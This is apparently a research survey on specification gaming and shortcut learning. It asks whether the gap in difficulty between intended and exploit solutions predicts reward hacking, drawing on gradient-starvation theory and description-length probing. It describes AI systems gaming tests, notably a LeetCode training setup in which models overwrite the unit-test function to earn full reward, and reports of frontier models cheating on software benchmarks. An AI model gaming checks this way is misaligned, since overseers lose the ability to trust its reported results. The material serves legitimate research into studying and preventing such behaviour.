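# Predicting specification gaming from the difficulty gap between intended and shortcut solutions

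## Specification gaming, shortcut learning and the difficulty gap

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective of a task without achieving what the task's designer intended. It can arise whenever people train a machine-learning system against a score, because the score is usually a proxy for a goal that is harder to specify. The system can often earn a high score either through the *intended solution*, which is the behaviour the designer wanted, or through an *exploit*, which earns the score without that behaviour. The *difficulty gap* is how much harder the intended solution is than the exploit for a given model. A simple prediction is that the wider the gap, the more likely the model is to learn the exploit during training. Most direct tests of this prediction date from late 2025 and 2026, and most use small language models that write code.

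### Specification gaming and reward hacking

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over so that its bottom face was on top, which was easier than lifting it onto the blue block. The *loophole*, meaning the flaw in the task or scoring that makes an exploit possible, was that the reward did not depend on which way up the block was.

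*Reward hacking* is specification gaming that exploits the reward or the mechanism that computes it, though writers use the two terms loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) treats them as synonyms or close relatives. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) sorts its cases by whether the system gamed a flawed training signal or broke a constraint that its developers thought the environment enforced.

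A more exact definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which the system actually receives. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) can expect to collect. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

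$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In other words, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room adds 1 to the true reward. Suppose the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning just the attic then earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. If the proxy rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards never rank policies in opposite orders, even though the proxy still ignores the kitchen.

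Safe proxies of this kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that once every policy is allowed, including those that choose randomly between actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Nearly every reward used in practice is therefore hackable in principle. But the theorem is about which policies exist and makes no assumption about the path that training takes among them. Difficulty might affect whether a particular training run ends up at the exploit.

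Current systems often take shortcuts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had tested on the same agent harness. *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, published by The Decoder, reports that estimates of the longest task the model can handle ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was treated. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an audit by the coding company Cursor in which 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes on a software benchmark came from retrieving a known solution. It finds mixed results on whether more capable models hack more often.

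### Shortcut learning

A similar problem has a longer history in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with correct labels attached. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by location, so it easily classified new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes were in different positions. Location was a *shortcut feature*, an input cue that predicts the label in training but is not what the task is about.

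Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, formalise this by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. They also measured how much performance can drop when a model relies on a shortcut. Their model predicted which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given problem, and it explained 85% of the variance on ordinary test problems. When they stretched the problems' numerical scale in a way that affected neither algorithm, the figure fell to 23%. A model restricted to features that the stretching could not alter explained 45% in both conditions, so relying on the spurious information looked like a large improvement until the scale changed.

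Both literatures describe a training signal that fits at least two solutions and does not favour the one the designer intended. In the stars and moons example, Geirhos and colleagues say the network could not have inferred from its data that it was meant to classify by shape. They count reward hacking as a case of shortcut learning. Their explanation of why networks take shortcuts so readily begins with how easy a solution is to learn, under a "Principle of Least Effort", a term borrowed from linguistics. Ease depends on the learner as well as the task, through the architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method. A different architecture can reverse which solution is easier. A convolutional network, for example, would not have taken the location shortcut, because it processes every part of an image in the same way.

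The settings also differ in when the shortcut becomes available to the learner. In supervised learning, both cues are usually present in the training examples from the first step, and the learner only has to weight them. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error on a numerical reward, the system must produce the exploit before the reward can reinforce it. A result about which of two visible cues a network relies on may therefore not carry over to an exploit that the model has never produced.

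Some cases appear in both literatures. Developers often train a reward model to imitate human judgements and then use it to score another system. *DynaCF* (2026) describes how such a reward model can learn a shortcut, such as favouring long answers, which the system trained on it then amplifies into reward hacking. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports shortcuts in agents trained by reinforcement learning to use software tools. The agents learned to choose a tool because of a superficial cue in the prompt, whether or not the task needed the tool, but the effect largely disappeared once the cue matched the task less than about 80% of the time.

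### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Most experiments on the difficulty gap use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a human or learned judge, checks the model's answer. The *policy* is the language model itself, treated as a probability distribution over responses. The model makes several independent attempts at each problem, called *rollouts*, and the program gives each one a numerical score, the *reward*. The training algorithm then updates the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring rollouts more probable and responses like the low-scoring ones less probable. The cycle repeats with new problems and the updated model.

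Models can game even programmatic checks. Wang and colleagues point out that such checks are objective but narrow, because they reward a checkable outcome regardless of how the model reached it.

"High-scoring" needs a standard of comparison, and a widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) takes it from the other rollouts on the same problem. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, approximate the resulting signal for a rollout $r$ on problem $i$ as

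$$a_r = \frac{q_r - \mu_i}{\max(\sigma_i, \epsilon)},$$

where $q_r$ is the rollout's reward, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive $a_r$ makes the behaviour more likely. If every rollout in the group earns the same reward, $a_r$ is zero throughout and the group has no effect on what the model learns from that problem.

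### The LeetCode test-bed

Several of the experiments use an environment that Wong, Engels and Nanda built from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises, for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They had Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, attempt problems rated medium or hard sixteen times each, then discarded those it solved every time. This left 992 problems for training and 238 for testing, with an average *solve rate* (the share of attempts that reach the intended solution) of 20%. They also made two easier training sets of the same size, with starting solve rates of 38% and 49%.

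A response earns 3.0 for passing all the unit tests, which are small programs that check the code's output, and 0.5 for code that compiles. The loophole lets the model replace the real test function with its own. No instruction, prior fine-tuning or length penalty encourages the model to use the exploit, and an exploit earns the same reward as a correct answer, 3.5. Each training step uses 16 problems with 16 rollouts each, and a run lasts 400 steps.

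Suppose that, of sixteen rollouts on one problem, two solve the task, one uses the exploit, and thirteen compile but fail. The mean reward is about 1.06. All three high scorers are about two standard deviations above it, so GRPO reinforces them equally. If all sixteen rollouts on a problem compile but fail, GRPO has nothing to reinforce until a later rollout uses the exploit, and that rollout is then the only success it can reinforce.

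Deng and colleagues reuse the problems and the reward formula, add a smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters, and build a second environment in which the model can tailor its code to example tests in the prompt. They define *onset* as the first training step at which at least half of all rollouts exploit the loophole.

Exploit rates from different papers on this test-bed are not directly comparable, because the papers count different things. Wong and colleagues count a response as reward hacking if it passes the test function it wrote for itself and fails the real tests. Deng and colleagues also count failed attempts, as well as correct solutions that come with a rigged test function. This choice matters when studying difficulty. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), which uses the same grading scheme, sorted held-out problems into thirds by difficulty. In one of its training conditions, exploitation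 in the strict sense was about 30 percentage points higher on the hardest third than on the easiest, but the share of responses that attempted the exploit stayed between 90% and 99% at every level. The 30-point gap is therefore not evidence that hard problems cause cheating, because the model attempted the exploit on almost all problems and its code was more often also correct on the easy ones.

Wong and colleagues' rule for classifying whole runs has some of the same weakness. It classes a run as reward hacking once exploiting responses outnumber correct ones, but easier problems produce more correct responses regardless of how inclined the model is to exploit.

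### Five meanings of difficulty

People who say that an exploit is "easier" than the intended solution may mean any of several things.

Researchers who call a shortcut easy may mean that its cue is easy to detect. This is the usual sense in work on shortcut learning, which distinguishes a feature's *availability* (how easily a model extracts and uses it) from its *predictivity* (how well it indicates the right answer). In the star-and-moon pictures, location and shape were equally predictive, and the network used location.

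In reinforcement learning, a more common measure is a behaviour's initial probability, which is how often it appears in samples from the model before any training. The solve rates of 20%, 38% and 49% measure this for the intended solution, and anyone with access to the starting model can obtain them with little compute. An exploit also has an initial probability, but a rare one may take thousands of samples to appear even once.

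The chance that a model tries a solution is different from the chance that the attempt succeeds. A model may seldom try an exploit that would work nearly every time, or constantly try an intended solution that rarely works. Initial probability is the product of these two chances, so it doesn't separate them.

Effort per attempt is the amount of text, computation or number of actions a behaviour requires. It is central to the theory of Wang and colleagues, in which optimisation pushes models into a proxy's blind spots because getting high reward there takes less computation. This mechanism is plausible, but it requires some way for effort to affect training. The LeetCode reward does not depend on response length, so in that environment effort can matter only indirectly, for instance because a longer program has more places to make a mistake.

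Lastly, difficulty can mean speed of learning, or how many updates pass before a behaviour becomes dominant. This measure is a poor predictor because it is too close to the outcome it is supposed to predict. If "easier" just means "learned sooner", the claim that models learn the easier solution sooner is true by definition. The difficulty gap can explain something only if researchers measure it in one of the other senses and compare it with what models learn in training.

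These measures can disagree, as they do in the LeetCode environment. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved about a fifth of the standard problems and essentially never used the exploit, so the intended solution was far easier by initial probability. The exploit was easier by the other two measures. An attempt at it is more likely to succeed, because a test function that checks nothing will pass any program, and it takes less effort, because such a function needs only a few lines while a hard LeetCode problem needs an algorithm. The training results matched these two measures, with Wong and colleagues finding that exploits came to outnumber correct answers in all ten runs without any countermeasure. Initial probability also does not reliably rank exploits against one another. Deng and colleagues report that a model which exploits more often at the start can take substantially longer to reach onset.

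Once "difficulty" is defined by a particular measure, three questions remain. The first is whether the gap predicts specification gaming, meaning that models exploit more when the intended solution is harder or the exploit is easier, after correcting for counting artefacts like the one in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. The second is whether developers can measure the gap before training, early enough and with few enough resources to act on it. The third is whether narrowing the gap reduces exploitation or only delays it. Developers could narrow it by giving the model easier problems, changing their order or adding a signal that favours the intended solution.

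## Why neural networks learn the easier of two cues

In the star-and-moon pictures, location and shape predicted the label equally well, yet the network relied on location. A linear model with two weights is enough to show how training can favour one of two equally predictive cues.

### Two cues that always agree

Suppose each label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and each example consists of two numbers. The intended cue is $x_c = y$ and the shortcut is $x_s = 3y$. Both reveal the label on every training example, so they are equally predictive, but the shortcut has three times the amplitude. The model's output is

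$$f = w_s x_s + w_c x_c,$$

and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would reduce the error. Changing $w_s$ moves the output three times as far as changing $w_c$ by the same amount, so $w_s$ grows three times as fast. A cue's contribution to the output is its weight times its amplitude, which makes the shortcut's contribution $3 \times 3 = 9$ times as large. The shortcut therefore supplies 9/10 of the output.

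If the model minimises squared error, training ends at $w_s = 0.3$ and $w_c = 0.1$, and the model fits every training example exactly. On a new example where the intended cue points to $+1$ and the shortcut to $-1$, the output is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, which has the shortcut's sign. In general, a shortcut with $a$ times the intended cue's amplitude supplies $a^2/(a^2+1)$ of the output on training examples, which is 4/5 when $a = 2$ and 100/101 when $a = 10$.

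The intended cue's weight stays small because the error runs out. Let $e = 1 - 3w_s - w_c$ be the remaining error on an example with $y = 1$. If the training steps are very small, then

$$\frac{dw_s}{dt} = 3e, \qquad \frac{dw_c}{dt} = e, \qquad \frac{de}{dt} = -10e.$$

At the start, $w_c$ grows as fast as it would without the shortcut. But the error now shrinks as $e^{-10t}$, instead of $e^{-t}$ with the intended cue alone. By the time the error is gone, $w_c$ has reached only 0.1, compared with 1 without the shortcut. This is called *gradient starvation*, in which a quickly learned feature removes the error that would have driven the learning of other features. Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error. Under that loss the error only approaches zero and the weights keep growing, but the 9-to-1 split is the same.

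The split depends on the two cues never conflicting in training. Suppose they conflict in 1% of the examples and the intended cue is always right. Only one pair of weights fits all the data, $w_s = 0$ and $w_c = 1$, and gradient descent eventually finds it. However, the model first fits the majority of examples with roughly the 9-to-1 split, then corrects the weights about 280 times more slowly. If training stops early, the model still follows the shortcut when the cues conflict.

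A model with more inputs can also memorise the examples on which the shortcut is wrong. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input was a perfect intended cue, one was a shortcut with ten times the amplitude that matched the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but even after 50,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It had used the noise inputs to fit the training examples on which the shortcut was wrong, and this did not help on new examples.

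Puli and colleagues attribute the preference for the shortcut to the size of the weights it needs. When several sets of weights separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards the direction that does so with the smallest weights, known as the max-margin solution. A high-amplitude cue needs only a small weight. They prove that using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions takes smaller weights than relying mainly on the intended cue, provided the exceptions are few enough and the amplitude and number of inputs are large enough.

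### Gradient starvation and simplicity bias

The term "gradient starvation" comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, who applied it to features that differ in frequency. Suppose every example of a class contains feature 1, a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contain feature 2, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Feature 2 is then conclusive evidence whenever it appears. They proved, for idealised data, that if training stops once the network assigns probability at least $1-\delta$ to the right class on every example of this class, its confidence on an example with only feature 2 is at most

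$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a required confidence of 99.99%, this bound is 72%.

They also brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats, and trained a standard network to tell them apart. It classified all the altered test photographs correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. The network had clearly learned to use brightness instead of the animals' appearance. The experiment is weaker evidence that it did so because of frequency, since brightness also covers the whole image and takes very little computation to detect.

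Two papers from June 2020 studied computational simplicity more directly. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a cue's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that cue alone. Their simple cue needed a single threshold. In their complex cues, the two classes alternated in five or seven bands along a line, so a boundary needed four or six pieces. To find out which cues a trained network used, they replaced some cues with random values unrelated to the label. Randomising the simple cue reduced performance to chance, while randomising all the complex cues had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex cues well when the simple one was absent.

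The same thing happened with images made by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph of a vehicle. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify by the vehicle. The *simplicity bias* could also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. When the simple cue allowed at most 95% accuracy and every complex cue allowed 100%, fully connected networks still used only the simple cue and scored about 95%.

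Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that they could predict such preferences from the untrained network. They tested how accurately a linear classifier could read an object's colour, shape and texture from the internal activations of untrained image networks. Colour was easiest to read, then shape, then texture. When they trained the networks on images in which two of these features both always predicted the label, the feature that had been easier to read came to dominate the activations.

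Later that year, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the mechanism a general definition. They split a network's behaviour into separate features, each with a strength $s_j$ and a final response $z_j^*$, which measures how much the trained network uses it. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

meaning that strengthening $i$ reduces the final use of $j$. They proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength under cross-entropy, in a regime where the network behaves almost linearly in its parameters. The definition compares end points and does not track gradients over time. As *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out, the proof does not explicitly show the gradients diminishing during training.

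A small change in the data can make a network ignore a cue it would otherwise use. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, several standard regularisers and a different optimiser did not bring back the curved boundary.

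Their experiments on images are harder to interpret. In one, the network classified handwritten digits as low or high, and the digits' colours were correlated with the labels. It scored 91.1% in training but 23.7% on a test set with the colour correlation reversed, whereas a network trained on grey images scored 73.0%. However, they had deliberately mislabelled 25% of the digits, so shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time, while colour predicted it 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the training set. Because colour was the more accurate cue, the result is little evidence about which cue was easier. Their test on photographs of celebrities is more informative because the task was to identify hair colour, which alone determines the correct answer. The network was right 94.6% of the time on average but only 40.4% of the time on blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training data.

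### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Strength in the sense of Pezeshki and colleagues combines predictivity with availability. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built datasets in which they could change either property and leave the other fixed. Each example starts from two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core (intended) feature, drawn from bell curves centred on opposite sides of zero for the two classes. The predictivity of feature $i$ is the probability that its sign matches the label,

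$$\rho_i = \Pr(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)).$$

The network never sees these numbers directly. It receives a vector with 100 entries,

$$x = \alpha_s u_s z_s + \alpha_c u_c z_c,$$

where $u_s$ and $u_c$ are random directions and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ are amplitudes. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available without changing how often it is right. A second way to vary availability, which they call nesting, passes a feature through several layers of a random nonlinear network, so that the learner has to undo more computation to recover it.

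When both cues are imperfect, even a statistically optimal classifier gives some weight to the shortcut, so Hermann and colleagues measured only a network's excess reliance on it. They tested each trained network on 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$, including many in which the two conflicted, and calculated how much more closely its answers followed the shortcut than the core feature. They then subtracted the same quantity for the optimal classifier. The difference, called *shortcut bias*, can range from $-1$ to $+1$.

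The core feature's predictivity was always 0.9. A network with eight hidden layers, trained on 3,200 examples, was biased toward an equally predictive shortcut once the shortcut's amplitude was larger than the core feature's. At high enough amplitudes, the network relied mainly on the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut had a similar effect.

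They next varied the network's depth and its activation function, the operation each unit applies to its summed inputs. With a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the amplitude, deeper networks had a larger bias. Among networks that differed only in activation function, those with the nonlinear functions ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero) and tanh (which flattens out at large values) had a larger bias than linear networks, which were relatively unbiased. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias.

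The linear networks in the experiments showed almost no bias, unlike the two-weight example, because their data were different. In the example, infinitely many pairs of weights fit perfectly, and the path from zero determines which pair gradient descent reaches. In the experiments, the cues were noisy and often conflicted, so one weighting was best. A linear model that reaches this weighting can cancel out a cue's larger amplitude with a smaller weight. The 9/10 result therefore holds only for perfectly redundant cues, and some other mechanism must explain the bias of nonlinear networks on noisy ones.

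Hermann and colleagues offer a theoretical account for very wide networks with one hidden layer, using a kernel approximation of how such networks learn. They measured how sensitive the learned function is to the scaling of each cue. In a linear network, the learned function is a single weighted sum of the inputs, and its sensitivity to the two cues is always equal. A ReLU layer adds a second component, which depends on the squared cosine of the angle between an input and the class average, and the two sensitivities are then no longer equal. If the shortcut has the larger amplitude, the network is biased towards it when

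$$a_s \mu_s > a_c \mu_c,$$

where $a$ is a feature's amplitude and $\mu$ is the distance of its class average from zero, which increases with predictivity. For a core feature with predictivity 0.9, a shortcut with predictivity 0.85 would need about 1.24 times the amplitude, and one with predictivity 0.6 about five times.

These thresholds are only a rough guide, because the derivation assumes that examples of the same class vary little. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, regard that assumption as risky for real data. The theory also covers only networks with one hidden layer, so the evidence that depth increases the bias comes only from experiments.

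Tests on images gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image and encoded the two hidden numbers in their colours. ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, was biased towards the larger shape even when that shape was less predictive. They then used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with the bird predicting the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, made the network rely more on the bird. The same changes affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs, though they trained only its final layer.

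### Revisions to the starvation account

Later work suggests that starvation often delays learning of the intended cue but doesn't prevent it. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained two-layer networks on an unlimited supply of new bit strings. The core feature determined the label, and a simpler feature agreed with it most of the time. The networks learned the core feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more strongly correlated with it, and training time rose suddenly above a certain correlation. But even when the two features agreed on 99% of the examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. When data was limited, the delay worsened final performance.

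Qiu and colleagues also found that separate groups of units handled the shortcut and the core feature, and that the shortcut's units kept their role after the network had learned the core feature. Some methods for removing shortcuts assume that a network learns the shortcut before the core feature, but in some of these experiments the network learned both at the same time.

The vanishing error can also favour the intended cue. Once a network has learned the shortcut, the examples on which the cues agree produce almost no error, so most of the remaining error comes from the counterexamples. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that this shift can be enough to overcome the simplicity bias in capable models. The same shift drives the slow correction in the two-weight model with 1% conflicts, and without conflicts nothing would drive that correction.

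Lim and colleagues conclude that the explanation based on small weights is incomplete, because the max-margin bias is not the only major cause of shortcut learning. They analysed linear networks trained with squared error, which does not push the model towards the max-margin solution, and found that shortcuts shared by most of the training data still dominated the final output. They also found that a feature with a larger average magnitude is learned faster but can end up with a smaller weight in the decision boundary. The cue a network learns first may therefore not be the one that determines its output when the cues conflict at the end of training.

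The role of the optimiser is less settled. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proves, within a game-theoretic model of training, that computing each update from the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while using small random batches favours core features. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, however, networks trained on random batches relied completely on the simple cue across a wide search of batch sizes and learning rates. This is hard to reconcile with the proof, and random batches evidently do not always prevent shortcut learning.

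### When the easier cue loses

Networks rely on the easier cue only when it is predictive enough, and how predictive it must be depends on the size of the gap in availability. In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a network an easy cue that a single linear layer could extract and a hard cue that required a nonlinear computation. The hard cue was right 90% of the time. When the easy cue was only slightly better than chance, the network relied on the hard one. By the time the easy cue was right 80% of the time, the network relied more on it, even though the hard cue was still more predictive.

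The amount of training data also affects which cue a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between a rule's complexity and how well it predicts the data. The penalty for complexity stays the same however many examples there are, but the penalty for a simple rule's mistakes grows with each new example. More data can therefore lead a network to reject a trivial shortcut that is sometimes wrong. It can also lead a network to learn an unreliable cue, if that cue is the more complex one and a small dataset would not have justified learning it.

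Pretraining can reverse the outcome without any change to the cues. Suppose the two-weight model has already partly learned the intended cue and starts at $w_c = 0.8$ and $w_s = 0$. Only 0.2 of the error remains, and learning the shortcut removes 9/10 of it. The final contributions are 0.82 from the intended cue and 0.18 from the shortcut, so the model follows the intended cue when the two conflict, even though the shortcut still has three times the amplitude.

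Experiments on the order of learning give partial support. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report an easy feature and a hard feature through separate outputs. The networks reported both accurately, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in their internal activity. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed this gap. The gap disappeared when they also counted activity related to any combination of the hard feature's inputs. The experiments measured internal representations, and the networks had to report both features, so the results do not show which feature the networks would follow if the two conflicted.

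Pretraining does not reliably favour the intended cue either. When Lim and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on the bird and celebrity photographs, its predictions still followed the shortcuts more closely than the true labels. Pretraining may make either cue easier to learn.

### Simplicity relative to a learner

Even in the two-weight model, neither cue is inherently easier to learn. The shortcut's share of the output can change while the information in the cues stays the same. It falls from 9/10 to 1/2 if a programmer rescales both inputs to the same amplitude before training, and to 3/4 if the optimiser instead moves both weights by equal steps regardless of gradient size.

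Researchers have defined simplicity for larger networks in many ways. Qiu and colleagues note that some papers count the linear pieces in a boundary, while others measure how much noise obscures a feature. They instead use how long gradient-based training takes to learn a feature. Their two families of functions show that a property of the formula, such as its degree, is not enough to define simplicity. A parity function depends on whether an even or odd number of chosen bits are on, and it becomes exponentially harder to learn as the number of bits grows. A staircase function of the same degree is much easier to learn because it contains shorter terms that the network can learn first and build on.

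Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define features rigorously and establish the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Lampinen and colleagues found the bias towards easy features across many models and optimisers, though some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task shifted or reversed it. Shah and colleagues found that fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the same simple cue, and that small input changes designed to fool one network often fooled the others. A ranking of cues by difficulty from one network can therefore be informative about another, but it may not carry over.

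Differences in difficulty that depend on the learner can matter even without a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that, even in balanced data with no obvious spurious cue, networks can perform worse on one group of examples simply because it is more complex for the model than another group.

*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026), which applies these ideas to reasoning in language models, defines the difficulty of a feature as the smallest number of examples needed to learn it to a given accuracy, within a fixed class of models and starting from random weights. The paper assumes that shortcuts are easier than genuine chains of reasoning by this measure. That is plausible for many tasks, but anyone making a prediction about a particular task would have to show that it holds there. The definition also leaves out pretraining, so it cannot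 capture how easy a cue is for a language model that has already learned to use it.

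## Measuring relative learnability before training

Which cue is easier to learn depends on the model, so a developer has to measure both the shortcut and the intended cue on the model they plan to train. The usual tool is a *probe*, a classifier trained to detect a cue from a model's internal activations. If a probe can detect the shortcut after a few examples but needs thousands for the intended cue, gradient starvation suggests that training will favour the shortcut. Several tests support this prediction, but all of them involve cues visible in the input.

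### Description length

A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how easy a cue is to learn. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. For a control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, which the probe had to memorise. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). A large classifier with enough data can learn even arbitrary labels, and its final accuracy does not reflect how hard they were to learn.

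Voita and Titov measure the effort as the length of a message. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the model's activations for $n$ examples, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability $p$, an efficient code needs $-\log_2 p$ bits for that label. This is 1 bit if the probe is guessing between two labels, 0.15 bits if it is 90% confident in the right one, and 3.3 bits if it is 90% confident in the wrong one. They proceed as follows:

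1. Alice sends a first block of $t_1$ labels without a probe, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until no labels are left.

The total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j),$$

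where $S$ is the number of blocks, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on those labels. This is an estimate of the cue's *minimum description length*, or MDL. In practice nobody sends a message, and the researcher just adds up the probe's losses on each new block.

Here is an example with 800 examples and two cues, each of which is either present or absent.

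| Labels | Bits per label, easy cue | Bits in block, easy cue | Bits per label, hard cue | Bits in block, hard cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401–800 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Total | | 160 | | 390 |

Without a probe, either set of labels would take 800 bits to encode. The two probes might be equally accurate after training on all 800 examples, but the hard cue's code is 2.4 times as long because its probe needed more data to reach that accuracy. A short code means the cue is highly *extractable*.

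On ELMo's lowest layer, the code length was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones, even though accuracy was higher on the random tags. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

Code length still depends on how researchers measure it. In the example, the first block adds the same number of bits for both cues, and leaving it out would raise the ratio from 2.4 to 4.8. Label noise is a bigger problem. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, even an ideal probe needs about 0.47 bits per label, so the code grows indefinitely with the dataset and the ratio between two equally noisy cues approaches 1. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) therefore subtracts the bits that an ideal predictor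 would still need.

That ideal cost is usually unknown. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead subtract what the trained model pays on new data:

$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n \, L_{\text{test}},$$

where $L_{\text{test}}$ is the trained model's average cost per label. If both probes in the example end at 0.05 bits per label, their excess description lengths are 120 and 350 bits.

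### Extractability and counter-evidence

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) reported the first direct test of whether code length predicts shortcut learning. The researchers started from an error by BERT, a language model that others had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the sentences contain the same words. The error was puzzling because probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, and in 10% of the training examples with this kind of overlap, the first sentence did not imply the second.

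They hypothesized that a model's choice between a target (intended) cue $t$ and a shortcut $s$ depends on the ratio of their minimum description lengths, $\text{MDL}(s)/\text{MDL}(t)$, and on the share of training examples that contain the shortcut without the target. The ratio is above 1 when the target is easier to extract, and the examples serve as counterexamples to the shortcut. To measure each cue's code length, they held the other cue constant and trained the whole model to detect the cue, whereas Voita and Titov had kept the model's activations frozen. The measurement therefore resembles fine-tuning with only one useful cue.

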